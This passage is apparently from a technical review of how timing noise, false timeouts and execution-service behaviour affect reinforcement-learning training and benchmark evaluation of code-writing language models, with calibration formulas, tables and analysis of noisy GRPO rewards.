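Timing was one of their three reasons. Another was that Codeforces hides most of its tests. Problem setters often design these tests to break particular wrong or slow approaches, and replacement tests tend to be weaker. The third was that about 30% of the problems accept several answers, so judging them takes a special checking program for each problem, which outsiders usually can't obtain.

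The benchmark covers 387 problems from 54 Codeforces contests held between May and November 2024, with at most eight attempts per problem. Quan and colleagues chose that cap to avoid burdening the site, and say it may make the models' ratings slightly too low. They also used only past contests, in keeping with the site's rules on AI, and withheld their submission software until they could seek permission from Codeforces to release it. Anyone repeating the evaluation has to rebuild that software and needs Codeforces to keep allowing such submissions.

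The same constraints rule the method out for training. Evaluating one model at eight attempts per problem takes at most 3,096 submissions. Li and colleagues generate about that many programs for three updates of the model, and their full training run would need almost 800,000 submissions. The original judge is better suited to checking a small sample, for instance to measure how often a local limit gives a different verdict.

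### Converting old durations into new ones

Developers may want to keep using program durations measured on an old machine after moving to a new one. Chambon and colleagues needed to do this because their speed reward compared a model's programs with stored durations of human solutions. Their execution service's machines, software or load might have changed since those durations were measured, so a direct comparison would have been unfair.

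To find a conversion, they ran the human solutions to 33 problems again. These problems had 10,841 solutions and 4,035 tests, and they repeated each problem about 20 times. This gave almost 27 million pairs of old and new durations. They averaged the repeated runs of each solution on each test, which left about 1.37 million pairs, and fitted a straight line:

new time = 0.6306 × old time + 0.0529 s

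To test the line, they fitted it to 32 of the problems and predicted the durations for the remaining one, then repeated this for each problem. The typical error was 13.9 milliseconds. A curve with one more parameter reduced it only to 13.7, so they kept the line.

The line shows that long runs became faster on the new service, but runs that used to take less than about 0.14 seconds became slower. A single multiplier can't describe both changes. The best one, 0.719, had a typical error of 54 milliseconds, almost four times the line's error.

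| Old duration | Converted with the line | Converted with the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.084 s | 0.036 s |
| 0.10 s | 0.116 s | 0.072 s |
| 1.00 s | 0.684 s | 0.719 s |
| 5.00 s | 3.206 s | 3.595 s |

The constant comes from the fixed delays around each run. If the old service added 0.020 seconds to each run, and the new one does the same computing in 63% of the time but adds its own fixed delay, the converted time is 0.63 × (old time − 0.020) plus the new delay. For the constant to be 0.053 seconds, the new delay would have to be about 0.065 seconds. The constant is therefore the new delay minus 0.63 times the old one, not a measurement of the new delay alone.

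A multiplier alone can still be good enough for pass-or-fail limits, because 53 milliseconds is a small correction to a limit of several seconds. This is why the Codeforces factor of two can work. But the developer should fit the factor on long runs. For a five-second limit, the line gives 3.21 seconds, while the multiplier fitted on all runs, most of them short, gives 3.60 seconds.

The constant is the most important part of the line for ranking programs on short tests. Suppose two human solutions have stored durations of 0.10 and 0.11 seconds, and a model's program now takes 0.12. Without conversion, the program looks slower than both. The line converts the human durations to 0.116 and 0.122 seconds, which puts the program between them. Conversion can change the new program's rank but not the order of the human solutions, because a longer old duration always gives a longer new one.

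Chambon and colleagues compared these ranks with the ones they got by timing the human solutions again. The rank correlation between the two was 0.54 without conversion and 0.96 with linear conversion, where 1 would mean the same order.

A program's position can still be wrong even when the order agrees. Chambon and colleagues placed one model-written program per problem among the human solutions, with 0% again being the fastest.

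| Human durations used | Average position of the model's programs |
|---|---|
| Measured afresh | 48.3% |
| Stored, no conversion | 67.9% |
| Stored, converted with the multiplier | 86.4% |
| Stored, converted with the line | 39.4% |

Using the multiplier was worse than not converting at all, because it shortened the human solutions' times on short tests, where the new service was slower. The line was much better but still placed the programs about nine points too high among the human solutions. An average error of 14 milliseconds can change the ranking because many human solutions finish within a few milliseconds of one another.

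### How quickly a conversion goes out of date

Chambon and colleagues later repeated the measurements on the same 33 problems, with nominally the same infrastructure. The multiplier barely changed, from 0.6306 to 0.6243, but the constant fell from 53 to 38 milliseconds. The converted time drops by about 3% for an old duration of one second and by 13% for 0.1 seconds, from 0.116 to 0.100 seconds.

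The multiplier may be less stable than these two campaigns suggest. For a later experiment, Chambon and colleagues chose conversions with multipliers from 0.59 to 0.72 to match the variation across repeated calibrations.

A shift of 15 milliseconds can decide the result of a strict evaluation. Chambon and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model only for correctness, then measured how many of its answers were both correct and in the fastest tenth of human solutions. They kept the programs and their measured durations fixed and changed only the constant used to convert the human durations. The model scored 38.8% with a constant of 49.8 milliseconds and 1.2% with a constant of 34.4 milliseconds.

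The score is sensitive because the human durations are short and close together. Half of the recorded runs on the larger tests took less than about 0.1 seconds, so subtracting 15 milliseconds from every human duration makes a typical one 15% shorter. The fastest tenth are even closer together, so a program that was narrowly within that tenth on most tests can fall outside it on most of them at once. Lowering the constant to about 42 milliseconds was already enough to reduce the score to 9.2%.

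The comparison between training methods was more robust than the scores. The table compares the correctness-only model with the best speed-trained model at three values of the constant.

| Constant in the conversion | Trained for correctness only | Best speed-trained model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.8 ms | 38.8% | 57.8% | 1.5 |
| About 42 ms | 9.2% | 22.2% | 2.4 |
| 34.4 ms | 1.2% | 4.2% | 3.5 |

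The speed-trained model is ahead every time, which supports the claim that the training worked. But the size of its advantage depends heavily on the constant, so a statement such as "more than twice as many fast solutions" holds only for one calibration. Scores from different calibrations aren't comparable. One of the 7-billion-parameter models, unchanged, scored 41.1% in these experiments and 6.0% in the main results.

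For this reason, Chambon and colleagues recommend rerunning all the models being compared at the same time and in the same environment. They also recommend fitting a new conversion for each timing-sensitive evaluation, and whenever the service moves to new machines, gets a new sandbox version or changes speed for a sustained period. Conversion errors of this size did much less harm when they affected only training rewards.

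### When no conversion works

Converting a time limit can only correct differences that depend on the duration. Chambon and colleagues compared their execution service with the local sandbox on their training machines and found differences with no regular relation to duration.

Pass rates in the two environments were close with a 10-second limit, because nearly all correct programs finished in time in both. The difference grew as the limit shrank. The table shows the share of answers that passed with a 0.1-second limit, using the same programs in both environments.

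| Model | Execution service | Local sandbox | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, correctness only | 0.84% | 17.91% | 21 times |
| 32B, trained for speed | 0.57% | 18.71% | 33 times |
| 7B, correctness only | 0.28% | 14.09% | 50 times |
| 7B, trained for speed | 0.56% | 11.20% | 20 times |

The local sandbox recorded much shorter times, partly because it left out the startup time that the service adds to every run. That startup time takes up much of a 0.1-second limit. The ratios look extreme partly because the service's pass rates are close to zero.

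Neither environment gives a usable comparison at a limit of 0.1 seconds. Chambon and colleagues point out that the local sandbox ranked the 7B models in the wrong order, with the speed-trained one behind, but the service made the same error with the 32B models.

Using 36,660 pairs of local and remote durations, Chambon and colleagues tried four kinds of formula for predicting the remote duration from the local one: a multiplier, a straight line, a power of the duration and a polynomial. They tested each on problems left out of the fit, and all four did worse than guessing the average duration for every run. The local sandbox therefore wasn't simply faster by some factor or missing a constant delay, since a formula could have corrected for either.

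The paired measurements suggest why. Many runs that finished quickly on the service took anywhere from a very short to a very long time locally. If a local time of one second can come from a program that needs one second or from one that needs 0.05 seconds and spent the rest waiting, no formula based on local time can tell the two apart.

The extra spread also made the tests look more useful than they were. Chambon and colleagues select problems for speed training if the run times of their human solutions vary enough relative to the average. On the service, 48.2% of problems qualified, compared with 81.1% in the local sandbox. Running every program faster by the same factor would not have changed this share. Much of the extra variation was probably machine delay, which a developer could mistake for differences between programs.

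When a conversion fails, the remaining option is to time the human solutions again in the new environment, alongside the model's program. Chambon and colleagues tried this in the local sandbox on three problems, and the model's programs still ran faster relative to the human solutions than they did on the service. New reference times correct for a machine's speed, but they also include its timing noise.

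## What wrong timeouts do to training

GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a false timeout also changes the scores of the other answers. The lasting harm depends mostly on whether these errors are random or repeatedly affect the same kind of program. Most research on noisy rewards deals with random errors, but timing errors are only partly random.

### Eight correct programs and one timeout

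Suppose a model writes eight correct programs for one problem. If all eight are graded correctly, every reward is 1, every advantage is zero, and the group has no effect on the model. If one program falsely times out, the mean reward drops to 0.875 and the standard deviation rises from zero to 0.331.

| Version of GRPO | Advantage of the timed-out program | Advantage of each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
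| Divides by the standard deviation | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Only subtracts the mean | −0.875 | +0.125 |

Training therefore makes the timed-out answer less likely, including its sound reasoning, and the other seven more likely, although they are no better.

The eight advantages add up to zero, so if all eight answers use the same algorithm, the updates to their shared steps roughly cancel. The remaining update affects whatever distinguishes the answer that wrongly timed out, which may be only its wording. But if that answer was the only one to try a particular algorithm, the model learns to avoid that algorithm.

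In a group with four correct and four wrong programs, each wrong one gets an advantage of −1 with division and −0.5 without. The false timeout therefore penalizes a correct program 2.65 times as much as a true verdict penalizes a wrong one here with division, and 1.75 times as much without.

On a hard problem, a false timeout removes a correct training signal, whereas on an easy problem it adds a wrong one. If only one of the eight programs is correct, a true verdict gives it +2.65, the strongest encouragement possible in a group of this size. If that program falsely times out, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from its one success.

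If each of the eight correct programs is equally likely to be the one that falsely times out, each program's average advantage over many repetitions is zero, since 1/8 × (−2.65) + 7/8 × 0.38 ≈ 0. Random false timeouts among equally good programs therefore make the updates noisier without pushing the model in any lasting direction.

### How random errors weaken the signal

The usual analysis of noisy rewards assumes that every correct program has the same probability of being rejected (the false-negative rate, FN) and that every wrong program has the same probability of being accepted (the false-positive rate, FP). False timeouts are one source of false negatives, and false passes are false positives.

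A correct program then has an expected reward of 1 − FN, and a wrong one has an expected reward of FP. If a share p of the programs is correct, the expected group mean is

p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP

Subtracting this mean gives the expected advantages, before any division by the standard deviation:

correct program: (1 − p)(1 − FN − FP)

wrong program: −p(1 − FN − FP)

With perfect verdicts, the two values would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply both by the same factor:

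J = 1 − FN − FP

If the sandbox rejects 4% of correct programs and accepts 1% of wrong ones, J is 0.95, so the expected signal is 5% weaker but points in the same direction.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the signal by a further factor, the standard deviation of the true rewards divided by that of the noisy ones. The table applies their formula to the same error rates, for large groups.

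| Share of programs that are correct | Signal left without division | Signal left with division |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 89% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 73% |

When 95% of the programs are correct, false rejections are almost as common as true ones. They inflate the standard deviation of the rewards, and dividing by it shrinks the real difference between correct and wrong programs by more than a quarter. With this division, even rare false timeouts noticeably slow progress on problems the model has nearly mastered.

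These percentages describe the average update. Individual updates also become more erratic, and J does not measure that.

### When learning reverses

J is negative when the two error rates add up to more than 100%. Wrong programs then receive a higher average reward than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the boundary on code in *Rate or Fate?*. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, with GRPO for two passes over a set of Python problems and artificially flipped verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose during training when J was positive and fell when J was negative, with the switch at about J = 0.

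Their mathematical model tracks the total probability of wrong answers to a problem. As long as J stays positive, that probability shrinks toward zero, so noise changes the speed of learning but not its end point. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as without noise. False negatives slow learning further late in training, when doubling the number of steps only halves the remaining error instead of cutting it to a quarter.

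In the experiment, noisy runs ended with lower accuracy because training stopped after two passes. At J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean verdicts. The standard deviation factor may explain why false positives reduced accuracy more. At this accuracy most programs are wrong, so false positives add more variation to the rewards than false negatives do.

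Timeouts alone can hardly reverse learning, because if no wrong program passes, J stays positive until every correct program times out. But weak tests combined with too tight a time limit could reverse learning on a single problem. Suppose 10% of wrong programs pass because they are fast and the tests miss their bugs, while 95% of correct programs time out on a slow machine. J is then −0.05, and training on that problem favors wrong answers even if J is close to 1 on all the others.

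### Why studies disagree about the harm

El Mansouri and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Rad and colleagues. They proved that if the training method penalizes moving away from the starting model, noisy rewards lower the final accuracy, however long training lasts. The reward pulls the model away from its starting point and the penalty pulls it back, so when noise weakens the reward signal, the two balance closer to the starting point.

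The size of this loss depends on the weight of the penalty. In one example using their formula, a model starts with 20% correct answers, and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. With a penalty weight of 1, the model settles at about 50% correct, compared with 68% under an error-free checker. With a more typical weight of 0.04, it reaches almost 100% with either checker. Large losses at ordinary settings therefore probably have other causes, such as too few training steps.

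El Mansouri and colleagues often measured large losses in accuracy. They randomly flipped verdicts on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, while training with the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows final accuracy, measured with true verdicts.

| Model and problems | No flips | FP 10%, FN 20% | FP 30%, FN 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
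| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

J is 0.7 in the middle column of results and 0.3 in the last. At J = 0.3, one model lost almost none of its accuracy and another lost more than half, so J alone does not determine the harm.

They also trained models on programming problems, but the noise came from a reward model, a language model that scored programs without running them. It accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of correct ones. Correcting for these error rates raised accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 8.6% to 8.7% for Llama-3.2-1B. These results are weak evidence about timeouts, which cause a different kind of error at much lower rates.

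The correction would not help much with timeouts either, because it can't identify the program that timed out unfairly. It subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. Subtracting a constant has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group mean anyway. If GRPO doesn't also divide by the standard deviation, the correction only multiplies all advantages by 1/J, which makes them about 3% larger in magnitude if J is 0.97.

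Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, compare 58 studies of faulty reward checkers and conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the answer. Only systematic errors give a model a property other than correctness that it can learn to produce or avoid.

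Even when reward errors are random, studies find very different effects on training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on a mathematics benchmark without noise and still reached 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. Using unit tests, Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the rewards for every answer in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the run without noise, while flipping them for 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

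El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. Gupta and Joshi note that a short test with clipping restored raised the accuracy of a noisy run by about 6 points, so part of the measured loss in accuracy may come from leaving clipping out.

One study in the survey is closer to false timeouts because its errors occurred naturally and were almost all in one direction. Its mathematics checker rejected correct answers that were in an unexpected format, and an audit found that 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. Fixing these rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. A strict checker that rejects correct answers can therefore cause lasting but moderate damage.

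### False timeouts favor fast programs

Ordinary timing variation causes false timeouts only in programs that run close to the time limit. These timeouts are therefore systematic in Gupta and Joshi's sense, and a model can avoid them by writing faster code.

The table uses the earlier example of one heavy test with a two-second limit and errors of 5%, and adds a machine that is 10% slower. Its values are calculated, not measured.

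| True running time | Average reward under normal load | Average reward when the machine is 10% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.70 s | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1.80 s | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 1.90 s | 0.85 | 0.19 |

With timing noise, the chance of passing falls gradually near the time limit instead of all at once, so among programs near the limit, faster ones earn more on average. The range of run times where this happens shifts with the load. Speeding up a program from 1.80 to 1.70 seconds raises its average reward by 0.01 under normal load and by 0.34 on the slower machine. The incentive for speed therefore comes and goes for reasons unrelated to the model's programs. In either case, programs that take 1.50 seconds or less earn no more by running faster.

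To measure the effect of a consistent time limit, Chambon and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different limits on their larger tests. With a 10-second limit, 46.9% of its answers were correct, and 20.6% were both correct and as fast as the faster half of human solutions. The figures were 46.6% and 22.1% with a 2-second limit, and 47.3% and 29.4% with a 0.5-second limit. Training with a limit close to the actual running times can therefore make a model's code faster without reducing correctness.

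Stricter time limits reduced correctness. Chambon and colleagues also set a separate limit for each test from the distribution of human running times. After 5,000 training steps, models trained with these limits gave correct answers 31.0% to 35.5% of the time, compared with 40.9% and 42.9% in two reference runs. Too many groups had identical rewards, which gave the model nothing to learn from.

When the model finds both fast and slow solutions to a problem, false timeouts could plausibly steer it toward the fast ones. But if the only correct solution it finds is slow, a false timeout marks that solution as a failure, and it goes unrewarded. No experiment has yet separated these two effects.

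Rare long stalls fit the theory of random errors better. They make both fast and slow programs time out, so they mostly weaken the signal by the factor J.

### Bursts

The standard analysis also assumes that errors are independent, whereas a busy machine or a struggling execution service affects many programs at once.

In this example, each update uses 1,024 programs, in groups of 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems, and for simplicity all the programs are correct. If 1% falsely time out at an even rate, each update contains about ten false timeouts, and about 15% of groups have at least one. If the same number of false timeouts falls entirely in one update out of 20, each of those updates has about 205 and nearly all its groups are affected, but the share of affected groups across training falls to about 5%.

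Wrong timeouts can occur in bursts or be spread evenly across updates at the same average rate. Bursts leave most updates clean but badly distort a few, in which errors from different groups are less likely to cancel. Later clean updates can reverse the effect on the model, and how well they do so depends on the size of each update step.

The effect on a single group depends on how many of its programs the burst affects. If all 16 time out, their advantages are zero and the only harm is a wasted group. If eight correct programs run before a slowdown and eight during it, the early ones can get an advantage of +1 and the late ones −1 only because of when they ran. Running a group's programs at the same time makes such splits less likely.

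Chambon and colleagues recorded four bursts of unusable results from the execution service after the first 1,000 steps of 13 long training runs. Timeouts rose and the average reward fell during each burst. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1 and depended on speed as well as correctness.

| Model | Training steps | Highest timeout rate | Average reward in the burst | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
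| 32B | 9,240–9,310 | 14.1% | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| 32B | 9,720–10,000 | 10.1% | +0.17 | +0.34 |
| 7B | 4,160–4,220 | 4.7% | −0.49 | −0.31 |
| 7B | 5,310–5,390 | 5.2% | −0.64 | −0.33 |

Some of these timeouts came from a rule for missing results rather than from slow execution, so the table doesn't isolate timing noise, but it does show that wrong or missing measurements can lower the reward throughout a stretch of training. Both bursts in the 32B model came near the end of the same run, leaving little time for their effects to fade before the final evaluation.

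### The model's own code loads the machines

Researchers set the error rate in experiments with artificial noise, but in real training it also depends on the programs the model writes, because running them creates much of the load.

A small increase in endless loops can double the processor time an update needs. If 1% of an update's 36,000 test runs continue until they hit a 10-second limit, those 360 runs add 60 minutes of processor time to the usual 53. If the sandbox responds by running more programs at once than it has cores, correct programs slow down too, and some of them time out.

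This feedback could partly correct itself. If the model drifts toward slower code, timeouts increase, training discourages the slowest programs, and the load falls. But the load can also rise because the model improves. Many sandboxes stop at a program's first failed test, so a correct program runs more tests than a wrong one. As the share of correct programs grows, the load rises, and false timeouts can cancel part of the gain in reward. A developer who sees the reward level off might conclude that the model has stopped learning.

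These loops are plausible but have not been measured. The nearest evidence comes from Chambon and colleagues, whose 32B model wrote more correct programs than their 7B model and so sent more large tests to the execution service. The service handled 98.1% of the larger model's rollouts without help, compared with 99.3% of the smaller model's. They attribute the difference to the extra load but did not vary the load to check.

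Rad and colleagues' formula gives the direction of learning at each moment, even when error rates change during training. It doesn't cover error rates that differ between two correct programs in the same group, and that difference creates the pressure toward faster programs.

### Changes to the training method

Chambon and colleagues made several changes to GRPO because their speed rewards were noisy and often identical within a group. At the start of training with a pass-or-fail speed reward, 40% to 50% of groups had no differences in reward.

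**Larger groups.** They also increased the number of rollouts per problem, to 16 in the main runs, but do not report how much this helped on its own. More rollouts make a group more likely to contain both successes and failures, and make the group mean less noisy. In a group of 16 correct programs, one false timeout gives each of the others an unearned advantage of +0.063, half as much as in a group of eight. The timed-out program's penalty is slightly larger, at −0.938 instead of −0.875.

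Larger batches combine more answers in each update, so a penalty on any one unlucky program has less effect. Across different speed rewards, larger batches improved correctness by 10% to 25% in relative terms. The share of answers that were correct and in the faster half of human solutions rose by up to 35%, and the share in the fastest 30% by up to 60%. Larger batches also reduce the randomness from sampling answers, so timing noise may not account for all of the gain. The improvement was larger at stricter speed levels, as one would expect if timing noise accounts for some of it.

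**No division by the standard deviation.** Chambon and colleagues adopted this change from earlier work and report no gain for it alone.

In their system, some machines generate answers while others update the model, so answers can wait in a queue. By the time the model learns from them, the execution service may be running at a different speed. Dropping groups of answers more than 30 updates old improved scores by 5%. They also chose not to store old answers for reuse. Old answers also come from an outdated version of the model, which is a reason to drop them even when timing is perfect.

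Finally, they compared rewards with different degrees of detail. The table shows results for the 7B model when the reward depended on how its programs ranked among human solutions. A "combined" reward scores a correct but slow program the same as a wrong one, while a "separate" reward gives credit for correctness and adds a bonus for speed.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
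|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, pass or fail | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Combined, in steps | 45.6% | 30.1% | 18.6% |
| Separate, pass or fail | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Separate, in steps | 47.1% | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| Separate, continuous, speed worth half the range | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Separate, continuous, speed worth a quarter | 46.4% | 21.4% | 10.4% |

A gap of less than about 2 points in the middle column could be chance, because repeated training runs differ. But the continuous rewards are clearly worse. Chambon and colleagues believe that coarse rewards do better because they filter out timing noise.

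A simpler explanation is that a weaker incentive for speed could also produce these results, even with perfect timing. The combined pass-or-fail reward gives a fast correct program 1 and a slow one −1. The continuous rewards separate the two by at most half or a quarter of that distance, and the model learned less about speed as the gap shrank. On the 32B model, pass-or-fail rewards beat stepped ones by only 1.1 to 1.6 points in the faster-half score, and continuous rewards were not tested with this ranking.

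### Training with eight different calibrations

A reward based on human running times also depends on the conversion from old durations to new ones. To test how much an error in that conversion affects training, Chambon and colleagues trained 16 copies of the 7B model. Eight used a pass-or-fail reward for ranking in the fastest 30% of human solutions, and eight used a reward graded by rank. Within each set, only the conversion differed. Its multiplier ranged from 0.595 to 0.720 and its constant from 54.5 down to 49.0 milliseconds.

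They then ran all the models' programs again under the same conditions and scored them with ten conversions. The table shows the gap between the best and worst of the eight models in each set.

| Measure | Pass-or-fail reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Correct and in the fastest tenth, lenient scoring | 2.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Correct and in the fastest tenth, medium scoring | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |

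Repeating an identical training run changes results by about 1 to 2.5 points, so these gaps may be mostly due to chance. Models did not do better when training and scoring used the same conversion. Changing only the scoring conversion moved the same model's fastest-tenth score by about 35 points.

Chambon and colleagues suggest that GRPO cancels much of the error. If a wrong conversion makes all 16 programs in a group look somewhat faster than they are, their scores and the group mean rise together. Evaluation against a fixed threshold doesn't correct for the error in this way.

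The contrast arises partly because the two tests changed the human times by different amounts. In the training test, the multiplier rose as the constant fell, so the two changes partly cancelled on short runs. For an old duration of 0.1 seconds, typical of the larger tests, the extreme conversions in training give 114 and 121 milliseconds, a difference of 7 milliseconds. Those used for scoring give 99 and 120 milliseconds, a difference of 21 milliseconds. Training may still be sensitive to larger errors.

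A wrong conversion stays the same throughout training and applies to every program in a group, whereas a random delay can change the order of two programs. The 16 models therefore provide evidence about steady errors, not random ones. A more direct experiment would add known delays of 5 to 50 milliseconds to each measured duration, recompute the timeouts, and compare which rewards break down first. Chambon and colleagues list this among the experiments they had no time to run.

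## Running tests on a separate execution service

Larger groups and coarser rewards make training less sensitive to timing noise, but they don't remove it from the measurements. Developers can reduce the noise by moving the tests to an execution service, a separate pool of machines that runs programs and returns their test results and running times. Chambon and colleagues switched to a service their company already had after their local sandbox gave the same programs widely different speed ranks from one run to the next.

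### From the queue to the verdict

A training machine sends the program and its tests to the service, where they wait in a queue. The service then runs each test in a sandbox with assigned cores, 1 GB of memory and a hard limit of 10 seconds. For each test, it returns a duration and a status, such as success or timeout.

Chambon and colleagues keep the 10-second limit even when a reward uses a stricter one, and apply the stricter limit to the returned durations afterwards. This wastes some processor time, because a program that is too slow can run for the full 10 seconds even if the reward would have rejected it after half a second. But it lets them score the same runs under many limits without running the programs again.

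Running the tests on separate machines stops them from competing with the model for cores and prevents a program that uses too much memory from crashing the training run. The other parts of the design deal with competition among the tests.

The queue limits how many programs run at once, so when many requests arrive together, they wait before their timers start instead of while the timers are running. In the earlier example of 96 programs on 48 cores, admitting 48 at a time halves the measured times without making the last program finish later.

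Running tests on a separate service works only if the time limit excludes time spent waiting. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang et al., 2026), a framework for training coding agents, sets separate time limits for the stages of a task instead of one for the whole task, so a sandbox that starts slowly doesn't use up time meant for the tests.

Assigning cores to a sandbox keeps other sandboxes from taking them, so a program doesn't have to wait for its turn. The program can still slow down because the cores share hardware, such as caches.

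Many services run their sandboxes on Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over a cluster. For each container, Kubernetes reserves an amount of processor time, called the request, and sets a maximum, called the limit. If each sandbox has a request of a quarter of a processor and a limit of one processor, a machine with 96 processors can hold 384 sandboxes. A program that takes one second when the machine is quiet then takes about four seconds when every sandbox is busy. If the request and limit are both one processor, the machine holds 96 sandboxes, and the program has a processor's worth of time whether or not the other sandboxes are busy.

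Overcommitment means allocating more resources than the machine has. Sandman, the Amazon service that Yan and colleagues describe, avoids it by setting requests equal to limits for both processors and memory, even though its sandboxes are idle most of the time. This guarantees an amount of processor time, but reserving particular cores requires a separate setting.

### The noise that remains

Chambon and colleagues' calibration runs, about 20 for each of 33 problems, also show how much noise remains on the service. The table gives the standard deviation between identical runs for the durations of human solutions and the speed rank of one model-written program per problem.

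| Quantity | Average | Median | Spread across cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration, relative | 9.1% | 8.2% | 3.5% to 18.0% |
| Duration, absolute | 12.4 ms | 9.9 ms | 6.2 to 26.7 ms |
| Speed rank of the model's program | 2.1 points | 2.0 points | 1.1 to 4.5 points |

The spread covers the middle 90% of cases for durations and all 33 problems for ranks.

In the local sandbox, the standard deviation of the rank was about 11 points, though on a different set of problems. Suppose a program's true rank is 27% and the reward requires it to be in the fastest 30%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the program misses the cutoff about 8% of the time on the service and 39% of the time in the local sandbox.

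Chambon and colleagues estimate that the noise moves a program's reward by 0.01 to 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the reward is graded by rank. With a pass-or-fail speed reward, the same noise costs most programs nothing, but a program close to the cutoff can drop from 1 to −1.

They also calculate that variation between repeated measurements accounts for only 0.9% of the total variance in durations, while real differences between programs, tests and problems account for 97.1%. These figures overstate how well durations can rank programs, because the real differences include those between a test that takes 0.08 seconds and one that takes 6 seconds. A speed reward compares programs on the same test, where they are often only a few milliseconds apart.

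Chambon and colleagues excluded six of the 660 planned runs because they were too unstable to complete on the service alone, so the table's measurements describe the service when it is working normally.

### Bursts without error messages

During training, Chambon and colleagues logged the share of rollouts that the service resolved without a local rerun on the training machines. In the worst of the four bursts described earlier, this share fell from about 98% to 54.3% within two log entries, or roughly 20 model updates. At the burst's peak, 41.6% of rollouts needed a local rerun and the timeout rate reached 14.1%.

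In the worst log entry, the service kept responding and its infrastructure error rate was 0.00%, but 6.3% of its results were inconclusive, meaning the training software couldn't read them as a success, a failure or a timeout. A monitor that counted only infrastructure errors would have missed this problem. Reruns were much more common than inconclusive results, probably because a single inconclusive test can trigger a rerun and a program may have hundreds of tests.

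In the other three bursts, the share resolved remotely fell to 63.5%, 79.9% and 80.9%. All four bursts occurred in three of the 13 training runs. Other runs with the same settings had none, which suggests that the bursts were caused by the state of the service at the time rather than by the reward or the model.

These episodes barely change a run's average. The run with the two worst bursts still resolved 97.2% of its rollouts remotely, compared with 98.5% for a run with the same settings and no bursts. The two bursts cover about 370 of 10,000 updates, or 3.7%. Chambon and colleagues put the affected part of the run at 0.4%, but they counted only the updates they logged, which were one in ten.

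Amazon's most common failures were easier to notice. In one campaign of 35 training runs, Yan and colleagues estimate that almost 9% of attempts to start an agent session failed because of a sandbox problem. Nearly all of these failed because the cluster couldn't reach the programs that approve each new sandbox. No code had run yet, so there was no slow run or failed test to penalize.

### Suspected silent slowdowns

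A service can also slow down while still returning a clear verdict for every test. Error counts and reruns then look normal, but durations rise and the speed reward falls. Chambon and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their 32-billion-parameter runs. The table compares that run with the one that had the two worst bursts. The reward figures cover updates 1,000 to 9,000, before those bursts.

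| | Suspected slowdown | Visible bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest share resolved remotely | 95.1% | 54.3% |
| Average share of local reruns | 0.0003% | 0.77% |
| Average reward | −0.14 | +0.34 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Average pass rate | 0.45 | 0.68 |

The two runs used the same model, data, reward function and settings. The run with almost no visible failures had a lower and much less stable reward, as one would expect if the service's speed had fluctuated.

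Chambon and colleagues do not claim to have proved this. Training runs with the same settings diverge anyway, because answers arrive in a different order and what the model tries early on affects what it learns later. The pass rates also differed from early in training. If they measure only correctness, a slowdown too mild to cause timeouts could have lowered them only indirectly, by pushing earlier updates in the wrong direction.

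Replaying the same programs could distinguish between the two explanations. Chambon and colleagues propose saving a fixed set of programs and recomputing their rewards while the service is healthy, slow and failing, so that any difference in reward would come from the service. They did not have time to run this experiment.

They have some evidence that moderate differences in the service's state do little lasting harm. For each of two speed rewards, they compared 7-billion-parameter models trained with the same conversion of human running times but while the service was in different states. The shares of answers that were correct and in the fastest tenth differed by at most about half a percentage point under each of ten scoring methods. The comparison covers only differences between whole runs, and a sudden slowdown partway through training might do more harm.

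### Checking the conditions before grading

Some wrong verdicts occur because a sandbox setting differs from what the developers intended. Yan and colleagues check for such differences with a small probe that runs inside the sandbox before the tests. It reads the cores the sandbox may use, its processor quota, memory limit and time limit. It also reads four settings unrelated to speed: network access, user identity, time zone and the seed Python uses for hashing. It compares all eight with the values the training job declared.

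A wrong time limit is hard to notice without such a check. In one case, the grading software didn't send a limit, so the sandbox used its default of 300 seconds and cut off test suites that should have had 1,800. A correct patch (a set of code changes) whose tests took 400 seconds would have failed every time, so rerunning the tests wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Known correct patches passed once Yan and colleagues restored the longer limit. The probe now rejects jobs that don't specify a time limit.

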